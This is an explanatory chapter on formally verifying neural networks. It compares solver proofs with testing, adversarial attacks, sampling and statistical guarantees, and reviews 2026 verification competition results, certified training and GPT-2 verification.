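### Maintenance of aircraft parts

Aviation regulators have begun to consider whether such proofs could count towards certification. *IPC Project ForMuLA*, published in April 2023, presents a joint study by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the manufacturer Collins Aerospace. Its test case was a neural network that estimates how much longer the mechanical bearings in airborne equipment will last. Ground crews would use the estimates to plan maintenance, so the network doesn't control anything in flight.

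The project used formal methods and statistics to examine the quality of the data, the network's stability and robustness, and whether it behaved as intended. EASA concludes that formal methods can provide evidence for some of the main objectives in its draft guidance on machine learning, but that the tools need further development to handle larger models. Collins Aerospace (2023) listed among its goals becoming known as a technical leader in the area and getting formal methods proposed as an "anticipated means of compliance", a way for manufacturers to show that they meet EASA's objectives. The company therefore has a commercial interest in the approach.

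*Assurance of Machine Learning in Aviation* (Kirov, 2026) describes ED-324/ARP6983, a standard for certifying machine learning on board aircraft, as still in development.

### Repairing a model and checking it again

After a sat answer, an engineer first needs to decide whether the model or the expectation is at fault. If it is the model, Kumar recommends a loop:

1. Train the model for accuracy.
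2. Check every property.
3. Use the counterexamples to choose a fix, such as a monotone constraint, different training settings or an edit to one of an EBM's lookup tables.
4. Check every property again, and repeat if any still fail.

The last step is necessary because retraining produces a different function. Earlier proofs don't apply to it, and a fix for one input may leave others wrong. Kumar's first deep-groundwater counterexample was 1.35 kilometres from a free face. After monotone training, the solver found a new one 11 metres from a free face. An engineer who tested only the old counterexample could have missed it.

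Counterexamples can also guide repairs that reduce a fault without removing it. In *Uncovering Discrimination Clusters*, Akash, Kumar and colleagues (2025) start from unfair pairs found by a solver and search nearby for more. They train a decision tree to describe where the failures occur, then restrict the network's behaviour with the tree's rules and use the failures to retrain it. For one income network, the number of discriminatory cases their search found fell from 2,245 to about 770. The repaired network is still unfair, and because the search is partly random, it may have missed cases both before and after the repair.

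*Correct-By-Construction* (2025) avoids having to repair a network after training by starting from one that is already fair. It uses Biswas and Rajan's tool to prove that the initial network is fair for every input, then trains the network in a way that preserves this property.

A model that fails a check overall may still be useful for the inputs where a proof succeeded. Biswas and Rajan suggest keeping the smaller networks that they verified for individual parts of the input range. The software could then use the network verified for the part that contains a given application. Applications from unverified parts would need another procedure, such as a human decision.

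### Explanations with a guarantee

Solvers can also explain individual predictions. Kumar looks for a minimal set of feature values that guarantees a given prediction, whatever the other features are. The method starts with all features fixed and tries to free them one at a time. Each time, the solver looks for an input that matches the values still fixed but gets a different prediction. If no such input exists (unsat), the feature is unnecessary and stays free; otherwise, it must be fixed again.

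The simplified two-tree model from the section on encoding is small enough to do this by hand. These are its tree scores:

| | Shaking below 0.42 g | Shaking 0.42 g or more |
|---|---|---|
| Groundwater shallower than 2.5 m | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Groundwater 2.5 m or deeper | −0.1 | 0.05 |

The second tree adds 0.2 if the free face is less than 1 kilometre away and subtracts 0.3 otherwise. A positive total predicts sliding. Take the site that violated the deep-groundwater property, with groundwater at 5.5 metres, shaking of 0.45 g and a free face 0.5 kilometres away:

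1. Free the groundwater depth. The total is 0.7 or 0.25, so the prediction can't change. The answer is unsat, and depth stays free.
2. Free the shaking as well. The lowest possible total is −0.1 + 0.2 = 0.1, so the answer is again unsat.
3. Free the distance as well. The total can now fall to −0.4, so the answer is sat, and distance must stay fixed.

The two unsat answers prove that the model predicts sliding for every site at a distance of 0.5 kilometres, including all those with deep groundwater. The original counterexample showed only that the model's prediction was wrong for one site with deep groundwater.

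A prediction can have more than one minimal set. If the groundwater were 1 metre deep, the distance alone would still be enough. But depth and shaking together would also be enough, because the first tree would give 0.5 and the second could subtract at most 0.3. The order in which the method frees the features determines which set it finds. "Minimal" means only that no feature in the set can be dropped, so a different set with fewer features may exist.

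The method needs one query per feature, so only four for Kumar's models. If a query times out, that feature can stay fixed. The resulting set still guarantees the prediction, though it may include a feature that isn't needed.

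## How does a proof compare with testing?

Testing means running a model on particular inputs and checking the outputs. Engineers can set aside part of the data before training, draw inputs at random, search for inputs that make the model fail, or have a program generate inputs from a stated property. None of these methods is a proof, but they measure things that a proof can't, and they often find a failure much faster than a solver does.

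### Held-out accuracy

Held-out accuracy is the share of correct answers on labelled examples that the model did not see in training. It estimates how often the model will be right on new inputs of the same kind, usually to within one percentage point with 10,000 examples. Because it needs labels but no definition of what makes a picture a cat, it can estimate how often a model recognises cats correctly, which no verifier can do.

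Two models with similar accuracy can behave very differently on inputs close to the test examples. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) compares two networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The first learned from images altered to fool it, and the second learned to copy the first one's outputs on unaltered images. The first classified 78.95% of the test images correctly and the second 81.32%. An attack that changed each pixel by up to 8/255 of its range reduced their accuracy to 42.48% and 0.52% respectively.

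The altered images were not in the test set, so they had no effect on accuracy. Kumar's most accurate earthquake model could violate all four expectations for a similar reason.

### Random sampling

Random sampling can cover inputs that nobody has recorded. Suppose a random input violates the property with probability p. Then n independent samples contain no violation with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 3/n, this is about e⁻³, or 5%. After n samples without a violation, an engineer can therefore say with 95% confidence that the violation rate is below about 3/n. For 10,000 samples, this bound is 3 in 10,000.

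The limit applies only to the distribution that the samples came from. If an engineer draws building sites evenly from the whole input range, the limit doesn't apply to the sites in a real city, which cluster in some parts of the range.

A limit of 3 in 10,000 also allows many failures. If the violating region has a probability of one in a million, 10,000 samples have about a 1% chance of hitting it. Raising that chance to 95% takes about three million samples.

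The three-input network from the first section shows how quickly the odds worsen. Its lowest output is −1, at (1, 0, 0), so all the expectations in this table are false:

| Expectation | Share of the input cube that violates it | Chance that 10,000 random samples include a violation |
|---|---|---|
| o is at least 0 | 1 in 18 | almost 100% |
| o is at least −0.9 | 1 in 18,000 | 43% |
| o is at least −0.99 | 1 in 18 million | 0.06% |

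For a solver, the three queries differ only in one constant, the threshold. The solver can minimise o in each of the network's two cases and find the minimum of −1 at (1, 0, 0), whatever the threshold is.

Whether such a small region matters depends on how the model will be used. A failure rate of one in a million may be acceptable if inputs arise by chance and each failure does little harm. At that rate, a model that makes a billion decisions a year fails about a thousand times. If someone chooses an input to cause a failure, the input's probability under random sampling is irrelevant.

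### Searching for failures

An adversarial attack uses the model itself to decide where to look. The standard method is projected gradient descent (PGD):

1. Start at a point in the permitted range.
2. Compute the gradient, which shows how a small change in each input would change the output.
3. Move every input a small step in the direction that brings the output closer to a violation.
4. If an input has left the permitted range, move it back to the edge.
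5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, often 20 times or more, and then start again from another point.

On the small network, suppose PGD starts at (0.5, 0.4, 0.5), where the output o is 1.2, and takes steps of 0.1. The first unit is active there, so o equals 3·i2 + i3 − i1. PGD raises i1 and lowers the other two inputs, and after five steps it reaches (1, 0, 0), where o is −1. This point refutes the expectation, while 10,000 random samples would almost certainly not have included a counterexample.

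From (0, 1, 1), the same search fails. The first unit is inactive, so changing i1 slightly has no effect and PGD leaves it at 0. PGD lowers i2 and i3 until it reaches (0, 0, 0), where the output is 0. The sum inside the first unit is now exactly 0, and machine learning software normally treats the slope of a ReLU as 0 at that point. The gradient for i1 is therefore still zero and the search stops, although raising i1 would lower the output. Almost any random starting point avoids this failure in such a small network, but in a large one restarts may not be enough. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, give as a reason for using verification that attacks are heuristic and can miss counterexamples.

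A counterexample found by an attack proves that the property is false, but if the attack finds none, the property may be true or the search may have been too weak.

### Attack bounds and proof bounds

Researchers often run attacks and verifiers on the same network and test images. They want to know its robust accuracy, which is the share of images that it classifies correctly even after the worst permitted change. Each image ends up in one of three groups:

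- The network gets the image wrong, or an attack succeeds. The image definitely doesn't count towards robust accuracy.
- A verifier proves that no permitted change alters the correct answer. The image definitely counts.
- The attack fails and the verifier reaches no answer. The image may or may not count.

The share of images still classified correctly after the attack is an upper bound on robust accuracy, and the share proved robust is a lower bound. A stronger attack can only lower the upper bound, and a stronger verifier can only raise the lower bound.

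Melis and colleagues report both bounds for networks they trained to be easy to verify. Their training method penalises a network when interval bounds on its outputs are too loose to prove robustness. They attacked the networks with AutoAttack, a package of several attack methods, and verified them with α,β-CROWN. MNIST contains handwritten digits, and TinyImageNet contains photographs in 200 classes.

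| Images and largest change per pixel | Correct without attack | Survive the attack | Proved | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 99.25% | 98.55% | 98.53% | 0.02% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 98.85% | 94.64% | 93.98% | 0.66% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 79.21% | 68.39% | 65.08% | 3.31% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 53.69% | 36.69% | 35.84% | 0.85% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 40.06% | 31.14% | 28.19% | 2.95% |

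For these networks, the two methods nearly agree. The attack missed at most 3.31% of the images in any row, and the proofs show that most of the images that survived the attack are robust.

One network trained only to resist attacks classified 88.67% of the CIFAR-10 images correctly, and 72.41% survived changes of up to 2/255. Both figures are better than those for the network in the third row. But the verifier could not prove robustness for any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each, and Melis and colleagues put the proved share at "≈ 0". Ten images are a small sample, and by the arithmetic above, ten failures are compatible with a true share of up to about a quarter. Even at a quarter, most of the 72.41% would be unresolved. This network may be the more robust of the two, but this has not been proved.

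Some networks trained this way are easier to verify. *Veriphi* (Deshmukh, Savin and Arya, 2026) reports proofs for 94% of CIFAR-10 cases at small perturbations after PGD training.

Attacks and proofs can also rank two networks differently. In a comparison that used the same verifier and attack for both networks, one trained with a rival method, CC-DIST, classified 69.97% of the images correctly under attack, but the verifier proved it robust on only 59.80%. The figures for Melis and colleagues' method were 68.38% and 65.20%. The CC-DIST network's true robust accuracy could be anywhere between 59.80% and 69.97%. That range contains the other network's whole range, so either network could be the more robust one.

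Each proof covers every permitted change to one image, but the proved share, 65.08%, describes only the images in the test set. For new photographs, it is an estimate with the same sampling error as ordinary accuracy.

An average can also hide the inputs on which a defence against attacks works worst. Jung and Szyller (2026), in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, looked for such inputs. They took the 1% of training images that seemed closest to the border between two classes and replaced each label with the most likely wrong one. After training, they checked whether a small change to the image could make the network predict the original label. For one common defence, the attack succeeded on 91.10% of these "canaries", compared with 36.82% of ordinary images.

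The comparison is not like for like, because a mislabelled image near a border should be easy to push back to its true class, so the 91.10% does not estimate how the network treats ordinary images. Jung and Szyller's distinction between the two kinds of claim is more useful. A certificate for one image allows no failures, so one counterexample within its range proves it wrong, whereas no single adversarial image can refute a robust accuracy of 63%, which already allows for failures.

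### Counterexamples built to escape attacks

When an attack fails and no verifier reaches an answer, nobody knows whether a counterexample exists. Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem in *SoundnessBench* by building networks with counterexamples at points they chose in advance.

Their 26 networks are small, with 10 to 75 input coordinates. For each network, they drew 20 random inputs and surrounded each with a box that allowed changes of up to 0.2 or 0.5 in every coordinate. In each of ten boxes, they chose a random point close to a corner to become the counterexample. A box in 25 dimensions has about 34 million corners.

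Training then pushed the network to give the wrong answer at each chosen point, but only by a small margin, because a larger margin made the points easier for attacks to find. It also pushed the network to give the right answer at the points that PGD had reached in the last 300 rounds of training, so the network was correct almost everywhere an attack was likely to search.

Zhou and colleagues then attacked every box with AutoAttack and with PGD, using 1,000 starting points and 5,000 steps from each. The attacks found no counterexample in 206 of the 260 boxes where one had been planted. They also found none in the 260 boxes without a planted counterexample, which may have contained none at all. A failed attack therefore did not show that a box was free of counterexamples.

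The planted points are hard to find because the failing regions are thin. In one network with 25 inputs, the average distance from a planted point to the nearest correctly classified point was 0.00026, in a box that extends 0.5 in each direction. If the failing region were a cube extending 0.00026 in each direction, it would fill about 10⁻⁸² of the box. The real regions may stretch further in some directions, but random sampling would have no realistic chance of hitting them.

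Verifiers rarely found the planted points either. In five of the nine types of network, none of the tools found more than 4% of them within the limit of 100 seconds per query. But a verifier that runs out of time reports a timeout, which leaves the question open, whereas people tend to read a failed attack as a pass. A verifier can also distinguish between some boxes that an attack cannot tell apart. In the simplest convolutional networks, α,β-CROWN proved up to 45% of the boxes without a planted counterexample. A sound verifier can never prove a box that has one, but three of the tools did so because of bugs. The benchmark was made to find such bugs, and *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) used it in the same way.

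These networks show that a strong attack can miss a real counterexample, but not how often this happens in ordinary networks, which are not trained to hide failures from PGD. For ordinary networks, the unresolved share in the table above is an upper limit. In the third row, AutoAttack could have missed a counterexample for at most 3.31% of the images.

### Property-based testing and MLCheck

In property-based testing, an engineer writes a property in the same form as for a proof, and a tool generates inputs to try to violate it. QuickCheck, a tool for the programming language Haskell, popularized the idea, and Hypothesis is a similar tool for Python. A run without failures is no stronger evidence than random sampling from whatever distribution the tool used.

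Narrow preconditions are a particular problem for testing. Sharma and colleagues used Hypothesis on networks that read digits from images of 100 pixels. The training data had been tampered with so that the networks would read any image with a certain pattern in a few pixels as a chosen digit, such as 4. The property was that they always did so, and a counterexample was an image with the pattern that a network read as something else. Hypothesis stopped after about 40 minutes because it could not generate images that met the precondition of containing the pattern. Sharma and colleagues suspect that 100 input pixels were too many for it. A hand-written generator that set the pattern directly might have avoided the problem. With a solver, the pattern can be encoded as a few extra equations.

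Their own tool, MLCheck, gives a solver an imitation of the model, as described in the section on encoding, and keeps the counterexamples that also work on the real model as test cases. It adds the others to the imitation's training data, with the real model's predictions, and retrains it. This makes the imitation more accurate where it had differed from the real model. With a small network as the imitation, MLCheck found a counterexample for every tampered digit reader in all 20 runs. An adaptive random tester, which spreads its inputs out instead of drawing them independently, also found many counterexamples when the digit readers' training data contained 1,000 tampered images, but found none with 10,000, when counterexamples were rarer.

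Sharma and colleagues also tested classifiers that sort encyclopaedia entries, with properties such as "nothing is both a person and a place". On four of six datasets, Hypothesis found violations in the neural networks as reliably as MLCheck. On the other two, it found none, while MLCheck found violations of two of the three properties. Specialised tools sometimes did better than MLCheck. In a random forest trained on credit data, a fairness tester found an average of 251 unfair pairs, and MLCheck found about 155.

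The size of the model under test has little effect on MLCheck, because the solver analyzes only the imitation of that model. The number of input features has a larger effect, and Sharma and colleagues expect difficulties with images of several thousand pixels. Although MLCheck uses a solver, it is still a testing tool, because an unsat result proves the property only for the imitation.

### SobolBox: "unsat" from samples

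SobolBox, a sampling-based tool by Sarthak Das, entered the 2026 verification competition. According to Ladner and colleagues, it spreads points evenly over the input range using a Sobol sequence, a standard way to avoid the gaps and clusters of random points. If none of the points is a counterexample, it starts optimisation searches from those with the most extreme outputs. If these also find nothing, it takes the lowest and highest outputs seen so far as the model's range, and returns "unsat" if that range satisfies the property.

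This range can be too narrow but never too wide, because every value in it comes from a real run of the model. A proof needs a range that contains every possible output. Bound propagation provides one, though it may be too wide. For example, if the lowest output in 10,000 samples from the small network were −0.88, a tester relying on the sampled range would wrongly conclude that o is at least −0.9. SobolBox's optimisers would probably correct this mistake, but in a large network they can get stuck, as PGD can. SobolBox's own description in the competition report calls its "unsat" answers "high-confidence but unsound".

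SobolBox gave 355 correct "sat" answers and 204 "unsat" answers that counted as correct, and came twelfth of 13 tools. The report also lists two results that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. A correct answer earned 10 points and a wrong one lost 150, so this approach gains points on average if its educated guesses are right more than 15 times out of 16. That may be reasonable in a competition, but an engineer who needs a proof has to know which tools guess.

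### What testing does better

A test needs no encoding, so it can't suffer from a missing base score or a wrong bound. It works on any model that runs, whatever its size or activation functions. It also runs the real program, with its actual rounding and order of operations, whereas most proofs concern an idealised network that computes with exact real numbers. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, point out that an attack on the deployed program never raises a false alarm about that program.

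Random tests can also estimate how common a failure is, which a single counterexample can't. If 50 of 10,000 random samples fail, the failure rate for the distribution they were drawn from is about 0.5%.

Attacks are also often the quickest way to find a counterexample. A PGD step takes little more computation than running the network forwards and backwards once, whereas branch and bound may have to compute bounds for thousands of cases. Ladner and colleagues' report includes a deliberately basic tool, SuperSimple, which runs PGD first and then tries CROWN and α-CROWN. It never splits a query into cases, so it stops without an answer if the bounds are too loose.

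| | Counterexamples found | Properties proved |
|---|---|---|
| SuperSimple | 1,007 | 544 |
| α,β-CROWN, the winner | 1,182 | 1,982 |

SuperSimple found 85% as many counterexamples as the winner but proved only 27% as many properties. These percentages depend on which queries the competition included. One benchmark, for instance, excluded most images on which a strong PGD attack had succeeded. Still, most of the extra work in a modern verifier goes into proving true properties.

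Verifiers usually attack first and prove afterwards, because a successful attack finishes the query and avoids what might have been hours of splitting. A failed attack takes only a little time. NNV, for example, runs the network on a fixed number of samples, then tries a coarse enclosure of the outputs, then a tighter one, and uses exact analysis last. Deshmukh and colleagues report that attacking first made their verifier five times faster.

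The order in which a verifier runs the attack and the proof search doesn't affect soundness, as long as it doesn't count a failed attack as evidence that the property holds. A verifier that stopped after a failed attack and reported the property as proved would be doing what SobolBox does.

### Statistical guarantees

Some methods use samples to calculate precise probabilities for new results. In conformal prediction, an engineer draws inputs from a distribution, runs the model on them and sorts the results. If the next input comes from the same distribution, its result is equally likely to fall at any position in the order. With 999 samples, the next result therefore has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of being lower than all of them.

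For the small network, the lowest output among 999 random inputs would typically be around −0.75. The engineer could then state that a new random input will give a lower output at most 0.1% of the time. This percentage is an average over all possible sets of samples, so with an unlucky set, lower outputs will occur more often than that. The statement can also hold even if the network outputs −1 at (1, 0, 0).

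The method assumes nothing about the model's structure and needs only enough runs of it, so it suits networks that are too large for a proof. According to Ladner and colleagues, NNV and its successor n2v both offer it alongside their exact methods. Its result means that violations are rare among inputs drawn in the same way as the samples, though some may still exist. The probability no longer applies if someone chooses inputs to cause a failure or if conditions change after the samples were drawn.

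Randomised smoothing gives a guarantee that covers deliberate attacks. It replaces the original classifier with a new one that adds random noise to many copies of the input, classifies each copy, and returns the most common answer. A small change to the input shifts the noisy copies only slightly, so it can't overturn a clear majority. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.25 and one class wins at least 99% of the votes, a theorem guarantees the same answer for every input within a straight-line distance of 0.58 from the original.

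The theorem is exact, but it depends on the true share of votes over all possible noise, which an engineer can only estimate from samples. The certificate therefore has a small chance of being wrong, for example 1 in 1,000, which the engineer chooses in advance and can reduce by taking more samples. The certificate also applies only to the smoothed classifier, so the original network may still change its answer within the certified distance. Getting the guarantee requires running the network many times for each prediction.

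## How large a model can be checked?

In 2026, a verifier proved properties of an image classifier with 138 million parameters (weights and biases), but it did not answer more than a third of the queries about two networks of about 70,000 parameters. Parameter count is therefore a poor guide to whether a proof is feasible. The allowed variation in the inputs, the operations in the network and the training method usually matter more.

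### The 2026 competition

The best evidence comes from VNN-COMP, which has compared verifiers every year since 2020. Ladner and colleagues describe the 2026 competition, which ranked 13 tools. Each *instance* consists of a network, a property and a time limit. Researchers, many of whom develop competing tools, propose *benchmarks*, which are sets of related instances. A benchmark enters the regular track if at least half of the participants vote for it. The 2026 regular track had 24 benchmarks, with 467 networks and 3,373 instances.

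The organisers ran every tool on rented machines that cost the same. Most teams chose a machine with a 24 GB graphics processor. For each benchmark, the organisers rescaled the points so that the best tool scored 100. A benchmark with 12 instances therefore counted as much towards the final score as one with 1,080.

| Place | Tool | Proofs | Counterexamples | Share of instances settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
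| 1 | α,β-CROWN | 1,982 | 1,182 | 93.8% |
| 2 | Vibecheck | 1,947 | 1,161 | 92.1% |
| 3 | PyRAT | 1,586 | 1,093 | 79.4% |
| 4 | NeuralSAT | 1,639 | 998 | 78.2% |
| 9 | SuperSimple | 544 | 1,007 | 46.0% |

Vibecheck settled only 56 fewer instances than the winner. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University made it in two months by directing Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, mostly running Opus 4.8. It combines bound propagation, zonotopes and MILP with branch and bound on a graphics processor. An older tool from Bak's group, nnenum, settled 1,378 instances, although it ran without a graphics processor and took part in only 13 benchmarks. Vibecheck's result suggests that a competitive verifier no longer takes a team years to write. But Bak has worked on verifiers for years and helps to organise the competition, so a beginner might not be able to do the same.

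Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University wrote SuperSimple, the basic tool from the previous section, to find out how much a non-expert could achieve with simple methods and modest hardware. It settled nearly half of the instances.

Verifiers have become much faster on the ACAS Xu aircraft networks. The 2026 benchmark checks the first four properties on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each, for a total of 186 instances, each with a limit of 116 seconds. Three tools settled all of them, including the five on which Reluplex ran out of time in 2017. α,β-CROWN took about two seconds for many of the proofs, whereas Reluplex averaged more than two and a half hours for each proof of property 1. Some of the speedup comes from faster hardware, and developers have had nine years to tune their tools to these networks.

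### What the solved share measures

A user can't expect α,β-CROWN to settle 93.8% of their own queries, because the benchmarks' proposers chose many of the instances to be difficult. They removed the images that plain CROWN could prove robust from two photograph benchmarks, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet. SuperSimple, which relies on CROWN and α-CROWN for its proofs, proved none of the 400 instances in these two benchmarks, but it settled 149 of 150 in a benchmark of malware classifiers.

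Other choices raise the share. One benchmark of sentence classifiers supplies 1,080 of the 3,373 instances, and α,β-CROWN settled all of them. The vote may also favour benchmarks that the participants' tools can already handle. The α,β-CROWN team proposed seven of the 24 benchmarks, one of them with outside collaborators, though it didn't come first on all seven.

Kaulen's benchmark of robust image classifiers shows how much the selection of queries can matter. Before the competition, α,β-CROWN had settled 95% of 60,000 queries about six networks, with a limit of 1,000 seconds (about 17 minutes) each. Kaulen then drew 60 of these queries for the competition, deliberately including 18 that had timed out, and the limit fell to an average of six minutes. α,β-CROWN settled 38 of the 60, or 63%.

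Shares from different years aren't comparable either. In 2025, Kaulen and colleagues ranked seven tools on a regular track of 16 benchmarks. One of the organisers' ideas for future competitions is to include benchmarks designed to track progress from year to year.

α,β-CROWN failed to settle 209 instances correctly. Of these, 190 came from five benchmarks of image classifiers, including 77 from vision transformers.

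### Five networks of very different sizes

The table shows α,β-CROWN's results on five benchmarks. Where the limits varied or the report gives only a total, the time is an average.

| Network | Parameters | Inputs | What may vary | Time per instance | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, an image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | From one pixel to every pixel | 20 minutes | 18 of 18 |
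| Image generators | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 | Each input, within a small range | 17 minutes | 20 of 21 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | Every pixel, by up to 1/255 | 100 seconds | 123 of 200 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 30 | Each input, within a box | 20 seconds | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| Drone stability | 275 | 6 | The drone's state, within a ring-shaped region | About 27 seconds | 80 of 80 |

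VGG-16 is easier to check than its size suggests. Its parameters are constants in the constraints, and multiplying by a constant creates no new cases. About three quarters of them are the weights of a single layer with 4,096 ReLUs. If only one pixel can change, most sums inside the network move very little, so few ReLUs can switch between active and inactive. The network then behaves almost like a linear function, which a solver can handle quickly even if it is very large. All 18 queries ended in proofs, but 18 are too few to show that VGG-16 is easy to check in general.

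The vision transformers have about 2,000 times fewer parameters. The α,β-CROWN team made these two much smaller than transformers designed for practical use so that verifiers might be able to check them. They have two or three layers, with three attention heads each, and classify about 60% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. A change of 1/255 is the smallest possible step in the brightness of an ordinary digital image. Even so, α,β-CROWN left 77 of the 200 queries unanswered. A tool called ACT reported all 200 as proved and received full credit because nobody produced a counterexample, but no other tool proved more than 123.

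The sentence classifiers have only one hidden layer of 128 ReLUs, so it's not surprising that the two leading tools settled every query, proving 418 properties and finding 662 counterexamples. The proofs don't cover the much larger language model that first turns each sentence into numbers.

A good verifier can fail on even a tiny network. PyRAT proved 15 of the 18 properties of VGG-16 but none of the 68 true properties in the drone benchmark, which require a neural network to return a simulated quadrotor to a stable position. The time limits explain part of the difference, but the drone properties also cover a wide range of states, whereas the VGG-16 properties cover small changes to one input.

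### What makes a query hard

With the input region and the function unchanged, a query usually becomes harder when more ReLUs are unstable, meaning that they could be either active or inactive. Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen's program Relusplitter uses this to create difficult benchmarks. It rewrites a network so that stable ReLUs become unstable, while the network still computes the same function. The three-input network from the first section shows how this is possible. Its second sum, s2, lies between 0 and 3, so v2 always equals s2. An equivalent formula is:

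> v2 = 1 + ReLU(s2 − 1) − ReLU(1 − s2)

At s2 = 0 this gives 1 + 0 − 1 = 0, and at s2 = 3 it gives 1 + 2 − 0 = 3. Both new ReLUs can be active or inactive, so a solver that treats them separately must consider up to eight combinations instead of two. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck settled all 120 instances in the Relusplitter benchmark, while SuperSimple settled 52.

A wider input region tends to make more ReLUs unstable. The first sum in the small network is i1 − i2. If each input may change by up to 0.1 from (0.7, 0.3, 0.5), this sum stays between 0.2 and 0.6, so its ReLU is always active and the solver doesn't need to split it into cases. If each input may change by up to 0.3, the sum can range from −0.2 to 1, and the ReLU becomes unstable.

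A network with few inputs is easier to check because the verifier can split the input ranges instead of the ReLUs. The image generators in the table turn five numbers into a picture of a road with a vehicle ahead, and a second part of the network estimates the distance to the vehicle. Some of these networks contain vision transformers, yet α,β-CROWN settled all but one of the queries. Another benchmark has networks with up to 67 million parameters but only two inputs, and five tools settled all 32 of its instances.

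The type of nonlinearity also matters. A ReLU becomes linear once the verifier splits it, but softmax and the products in attention remain curved however often they are split. Activations that output only +1 or −1 are difficult for a different reason. They are flat except for a single jump, so their gradient gives an attack no direction to follow. On binarised networks that recognise traffic signs, α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 36 of 45 instances, Vibecheck for 22 and PyRAT for one, and no tool proved any property.

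A model's size most directly affects how much memory a verifier needs. When CROWN works backwards from one layer to another, it needs a coefficient for each pair of units. For two layers of 100,000 units each, that is 10 billion coefficients. At four bytes each, they take up 40 GB, which is more than the 24 GB processors in the competition can hold. Verifiers can save memory by computing bounds in batches or only for the units that need them. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* adapts two techniques from the training of large models so that several processors can share the matrices. This allows larger networks to fit in memory, but it doesn't reduce the number of cases.

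### Training a network to be provable

Developers can make proofs easier through certified training, the method used to train Melis and colleagues' networks. The training program adjusts the weights to improve the worst result that interval bounds allow for any permitted change to an image. This favours weights that keep the intervals narrow, which leaves fewer unstable ReLUs. But a network with narrow intervals also responds less to its input, so it may miss real differences, such as those between a cat and a dog.

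The six networks in Kaulen's benchmark use a method called MTL-IBP, which mixes two penalties:

> total penalty = (1 − w) · penalty under attack + w · penalty from interval bounds

With w = 0, the network learns only to resist attacks, which often leaves it hard to verify. Raising w makes proofs easier but usually lowers accuracy. The table gives α,β-CROWN's results on 10,000 queries for each network. CNN-7 is a convolutional network with seven layers, and the wide version has more units in each layer.

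| Images and largest change per pixel | Network | Correct without changes | Proved robust | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN-7 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN-7 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CNN-7 | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
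| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

Altogether, 2,994 of the 60,000 queries (4.99%) timed out. At 1,000 seconds each, they used about 35 days of machine time. This rate makes the networks look easier to verify than they are, because it includes queries where the network gets the unaltered image wrong. That image is already a counterexample, so the verifier doesn't need to search for one. The networks classified the unaltered image correctly in about 36,700 of the queries, and around 8% of those timed out.

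The loss of accuracy is clearest for CIFAR-10, where training for changes of up to 8/255 instead of 2/255 lowered CNN-7's accuracy from 83.54% to 57.19%. Fewer queries timed out, although a wider region normally makes proofs harder. This is probably because training for larger changes requires much narrower intervals, which fix more of the ReLUs. The verifier also had fewer correctly classified images to check.

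At 2/255, the wide network was 1.8 percentage points more accurate than CNN-7, but the share of images on which α,β-CROWN proved it robust was 5.8 points lower. Because α,β-CROWN timed out on some images, the wide network's true robust accuracy could be anywhere from 60.28% to 74.61%, and CNN-7's from 66.04% to 72.62%, so either network could be more robust.

Certified training produces a different network, so it doesn't help someone who wants to check a finished model as it is. The developer has to be willing to retrain and accept some loss of accuracy.

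### Language models

Language models combine several of these difficulties. They have many layers, attention in every layer, and thousands of input numbers. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), Zhang, Huang and colleagues checked the predictions of GPT-2 small, a model with 124 million parameters that OpenAI released in 2019. They knew of no earlier attempt to verify the final output of a transformer of that size.

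GPT-2 small represents each token, a word or part of a word, as a list of 768 numbers called an embedding. Zhang and colleagues checked whether the model would still predict the same next token if every number in the prompt's embeddings changed by up to 0.002. They tested 50 prompts, which took about 18 seconds each. For 45 of them, their method found that the predicted token would stay ahead of the rest of the 20 most likely tokens. When they compared it with all of the roughly 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary, the count fell from 45 prompts to 20.

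The input region allows changes of 0.001 to 0.002, which, according to Zhang and colleagues, cover only 3% to 7% of the distance to the nearest different token. The region therefore contains no text other than the original prompt, so the result doesn't cover replacing even one word.

The 20 results also aren't proofs. The method replaces the model's layers with a linear approximation around the prompt and adds an allowance for the error. For a proof, the allowance must be at least as large as the true error everywhere in the region. Zhang and colleagues estimated the error from samples and doubled it, which makes an underestimate less likely but can't rule it out. They have a formula for a guaranteed allowance, but on a small four-layer transformer it gave a value at least 75 times larger than the sampled estimate. They call their results sound and report that attacks found no counterexample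 in 450 combinations of input and region size, but the failure of those attacks doesn't show that the allowance was large enough.

Their results are tighter for questions about a single step inside the model. One such question is whether an attention head (one of several units in a layer that compute attention separately) always gives the most weight to the same token. The next table compares the share of cases their method certified with the share in which attacks found no change. All the results except the first-layer one rely on the sampled allowance.

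| Model and layer | Largest change | Certified | Survived attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, first layer | 0.001 | 70.2% | 72.7% |
| GPT-2 small, second layer | 0.001 | 47.9% | 78.1% |
| GPT-2 medium, second layer | 0.0005 | 41.1% | 90.9% |

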